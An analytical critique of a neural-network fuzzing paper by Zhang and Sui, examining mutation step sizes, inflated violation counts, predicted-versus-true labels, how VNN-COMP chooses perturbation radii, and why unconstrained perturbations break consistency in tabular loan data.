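### Steps in proportion to the bounds

A mutation needs a step size. Zhang and Sui's rule for coordinate i is

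stepᵢ = (uᵢ − lᵢ) × s,

where s is a number between 0 and 1 that applies to all coordinates. With s = 0.1, ten full steps cross the box in any direction. They compare this with a shared step, which is s times the average width of the box, and with a fixed step of 0.01.

Take a loan whose amount may vary from 9,000 to 11,000 euros and whose interest rate may vary from 0.04 to 0.06. With s = 0.1, the three rules give:

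| Rule | Step for both or each | Steps to cross the amount's range | Steps to cross the rate's range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed step | 0.01 | 200,000 | 2 |
| Shared step | about 100 | 20 | less than 1 |
| Own step | 200 for the amount, 0.002 for the rate | 10 | 10 |

With the fixed step, the amount hardly moves. With the shared step, the rate jumps far outside its limits and the clamp puts it back on one edge or the other, so the search almost never tries a rate of 0.05. Only the separate steps explore both columns. (Rescaling every column to a similar range before training would remove much of the difference.)

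Zhang and Sui's evaluation doesn't include such a case, because all six networks classify pictures. If every pixel has the same width, the shared step and the separate steps are identical. In the main runs, separate steps produced only 2% to 9% more violations than the shared step, and five repeated runs at each batch size showed no significant difference. On TinyImageNet, separate steps found 38% more violations at s = 0.05 but 16% fewer at s = 0.3.

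### What the violation counts measure

The paper reports that the batch fuzzer achieves up to 40 times the throughput and 4 times the violations of a sequential baseline, which tests one input at a time. Zhang and Sui wrote this baseline, with the fixed step of 0.01, because DeepHunter has no official open-source version. The baseline ran for a minute on each specification, while the batch fuzzer ran for a minute on each network. The batch figures below are for separate steps.

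| Dataset | Networks | Specifications | Inputs per second, baseline | Inputs per second, batch | Violations, baseline | Violations, batch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic signs | 3 | about 44 | 79.6 | 417.9 | 19,229 | 75,208 |
| CIFAR-100 | 2 | 199 | 15.2 | 524.0 | 14,562 | 61,527 |
| TinyImageNet | 1 | 199 | 10.9 | 430.7 | 16,890 | 25,274 |

The gain in speed is plausible, since graphics processors are built for batches. The violation counts are harder to interpret. At 417.9 inputs per second, three one-minute runs on traffic signs produce about 75,200 inputs, and the fuzzer reported 75,208 violations, so practically every input it tested was a violation. The same calculation gives a violation rate of about 98% for the other two datasets, but only 8% to 13% for the baseline.

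The energy rule could explain this. Suppose the corpus holds 100 seeds with an energy of 10 each. After 1,000 violations, the violating inputs have 100,000 of the 101,000 units of energy, so 99% of draws go to inputs that already fail. Their mutants will mostly fail too. The baseline can't concentrate like this because it has to move on to the next specification every minute.

Four times as many violations therefore needn't mean four times as many faults. The number of specifications with at least one violation would be more useful, but Zhang and Sui don't report it. For traffic signs, that number would be small anyway. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) describe the benchmark these specifications come from in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*. Its designers picked three pictures per network and used each at five radii, so the 75,208 violations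 concern at most nine pictures.

The baseline's count for traffic signs is also uncertain. In a separate comparison over time, the batch fuzzer led by 34,586 violations after an hour. If the batch fuzzer's total was still 75,208, the baseline found 40,622, more than twice its count in the main results, and the ratio of the two totals drops from 3.9 to 1.9.

### The model's own answer as the expected one

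Zhang and Sui define the required class as the one with the highest score at the seed, which is the seed's predicted label, not its true label. If the model misclassifies the seed, the specification requires that wrong class throughout the box, and a mutant that the model classifies correctly counts as a violation.

Elsewhere in the same paper, the fuzzer stores the dataset's label for each seed and reports a violation when the model's answer differs from it. The two definitions give different results for a misclassified seed. Suppose a picture shows a 50 km/h sign, the model reads it as 80, and the mutant still shows a 50:

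| Model's answer for the mutant | Correct? | Violation if the predicted label is required | Violation if the dataset's label is required |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | no | no | yes |
| 50 | yes | yes | no |
| 30 | no | yes | yes |

If the fuzzer checks outputs against the dataset's label, the violations it reports are real errors as long as the sign still reads 50. But the model misclassifies the seed before the fuzzer adds any noise, so we learn nothing about the noise from these errors. The seed's first failing mutant gets an energy of 100, and the fuzzer then spends much of its time on a picture the model never classified correctly.

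Misclassified seeds are common unless somebody removes them. *The Third International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2022)* (2022) reports that, in the original version of these benchmarks, the two CIFAR-100 designs that Zhang and Sui use correctly classified 54.57% and 53.24% of ordinary test images, and the TinyImageNet network 35.04%. The benchmark designers kept only correctly classified images that year, as did the designers of a CIFAR-10 benchmark in *The Second International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2021)* (2021).

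Ladner and colleagues mention no such filter for the traffic signs. The weakest of the three networks correctly classifies 81.54% of German test signs, so if its designers chose three pictures at random, there is a 46% chance that it misclassifies at least one.

If the model classifies the seed correctly, the two definitions agree, and a violation is a real error if the mutant kept the seed's class. Zhang and Sui assume that every point in the box keeps that class and don't test this with people. For CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet the assumption is safe for nearly any picture, because the benchmark's radius is 1/255, or one grey level.

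The assumption that an altered input keeps its class is less safe for the traffic signs, which have radii of 1, 3, 5, 10 and 15. These are presumably grey levels, since a radius of 1 on a scale of 0 to 1 would allow any picture. The smallest pictures measure 30 by 30 pixels, and half of the fuzzer's rounds search along the gradient. When a similar search altered CIFAR-10 photographs by 8 grey levels, people rejected some of the original labels, so someone should look at the signs altered by 10 or 15.

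### How a verification competition sets its radii

VNN-COMP is an annual contest for programs that prove or disprove specifications. In 2026 it ranked 13 programs, which earned 10 points for a correct result and lost 150 for an incorrect one. Teams propose the benchmarks themselves and choose the radii:

| Benchmark | Radius | How its designers chose the problems |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet | 1/255 | radius chosen for difficulty |
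| Vision transformers on CIFAR-10 | 1/255 | kept images that neither an attack nor a simple proof could settle |
| Certified networks | 2/255 and 8/255 on CIFAR-10, 1/255 on TinyImageNet | radius matched to each network, images sampled by how long a proof takes |
| Traffic signs | 1, 3, 5, 10 and 15 | fixed list of radii, random images |
| OVAL21 | separate for each image and network, up to 16/255 | searched for a radius that makes the problem hard |

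For CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet, the report on the 2022 contest gives the reason as "the appropriate level of difficulty". OVAL21, some of whose problems another benchmark reused in 2026, matches the radius to the difficulty most closely. Its designers look for the smallest radius at which a simple proof fails and the largest at which an attack still fails, then choose a radius two thirds of the way from the first to the second. If the proof fails from 3/255 and the attack fails up to 9/255, the radius is 7/255. The same photograph therefore gets a different radius when the network changes, although people would label the altered photographs the same way whichever network was tested.

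None of the descriptions that Ladner and colleagues print justifies a radius by how people label the altered inputs. The contest doesn't need such a justification, because it compares programs on a mathematical question, and a proof is equally hard whatever the picture shows. Since 2026, the organisers have required a counterexample to lie in the box without any rounding tolerance, and a reference program recomputes the network's answer. A tester who reuses the files gets boxes that are suitably hard for verifiers, but still has to check whether every picture in them keeps its class.

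Two benchmarks do start from changes that should keep the class, and in both, the bounds differ between input dimensions. MetaRoom contains pictures of indoor objects seen by a camera that moves by, for example, a hundredth of a millimetre. Its designers record the lowest and highest value of each pixel during the movement and use these as the bounds of the box. safeNLP's designers reword a sentence without changing its meaning, convert each version into 30 numbers, and take the smallest box that contains all the versions.

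These boxes also contain combinations of values that the original change never produces. As the camera moves, one pixel may brighten while its neighbour darkens, but the box also allows both to brighten. A point in the safeNLP box may not correspond to any sentence, or may correspond to one with a different meaning.

### Range clipping in a table of loans

The same problem is worse in tables, where the columns often depend on each other. Consider a loan of 12,000 euros at 1% interest per month, repaid in 36 equal instalments. The standard formula gives an instalment of

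12,000 × 0.01 / (1 − 1.01⁻³⁶) = 398.57 euros.

Now let the amount and the instalment vary by up to 10%, and keep the interest rate and the term fixed:

| Column | Range in the training data | Seed | Altered row |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amount | 1,000 to 40,000 | 12,000 | 13,200 |
| Term in months | 12 to 60 | 36 | 36 |
| Instalment | 30 to 1,500 | 398.57 | 358.71 |

Every value is within its training range and within 10% of the seed, so neither kind of clipping changes anything. But 36 instalments of 358.71 euros add up to 12,913.56 euros, which is less than the borrower received and therefore inconsistent with interest of 1% a month. Most combinations of permitted values in this table are contradictory, whereas any combination of permitted pixel values still forms a picture, even if it shows only static.

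Simonetto, Ghamizi and Desjardins (2023), in *Constrained Adaptive Attacks*, give such relationships as one reason tests designed for images don't suit tables. Other reasons are that some columns hold categories instead of quantities and some can't change at all. Their attack combines a gradient search with another kind of search to find rows that obey the constraints but that a network misclassifies. They try it on credit scoring, phishing and botnet detection.

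Ignoring the constraints can make a model look more or less robust than it is. *TabularBench* (2024), which compares networks for tabular data, reports that ignoring them overstates robustness and leads people to choose worse designs and defences. One likely reason is that an unconstrained search produces mostly impossible rows, so few successful attacks remain once the tester discards them. If the tester keeps those rows, the test understates robustness because it counts failures that could never happen.

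VNN-LIB 2.0 can express the missing condition. Its grammar allows multiplication and comparison of input variables, so a file can require that the term times the instalment is at least the amount. Zhang and Sui's fuzzer clamps each coordinate separately, so it would need a new projection to enforce this condition.

Taking the instalment out of the box is simpler. The fuzzer would vary the amount, the rate and the term, and a layer added in front of the network would calculate the instalment from them. A CIFAR-10 benchmark in the 2022 contest used the same method for bias fields, which are gradual changes in brightness across a picture. Its box had only 16 coordinates, and an added layer turned them into a whole altered picture.

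The added layer makes each row consistent, but people can't check a row's label by looking at it, as they can with an altered image of a 3. A loan's label may record whether the borrower repaid it, and an altered loan has no repayment record because nobody took it out.
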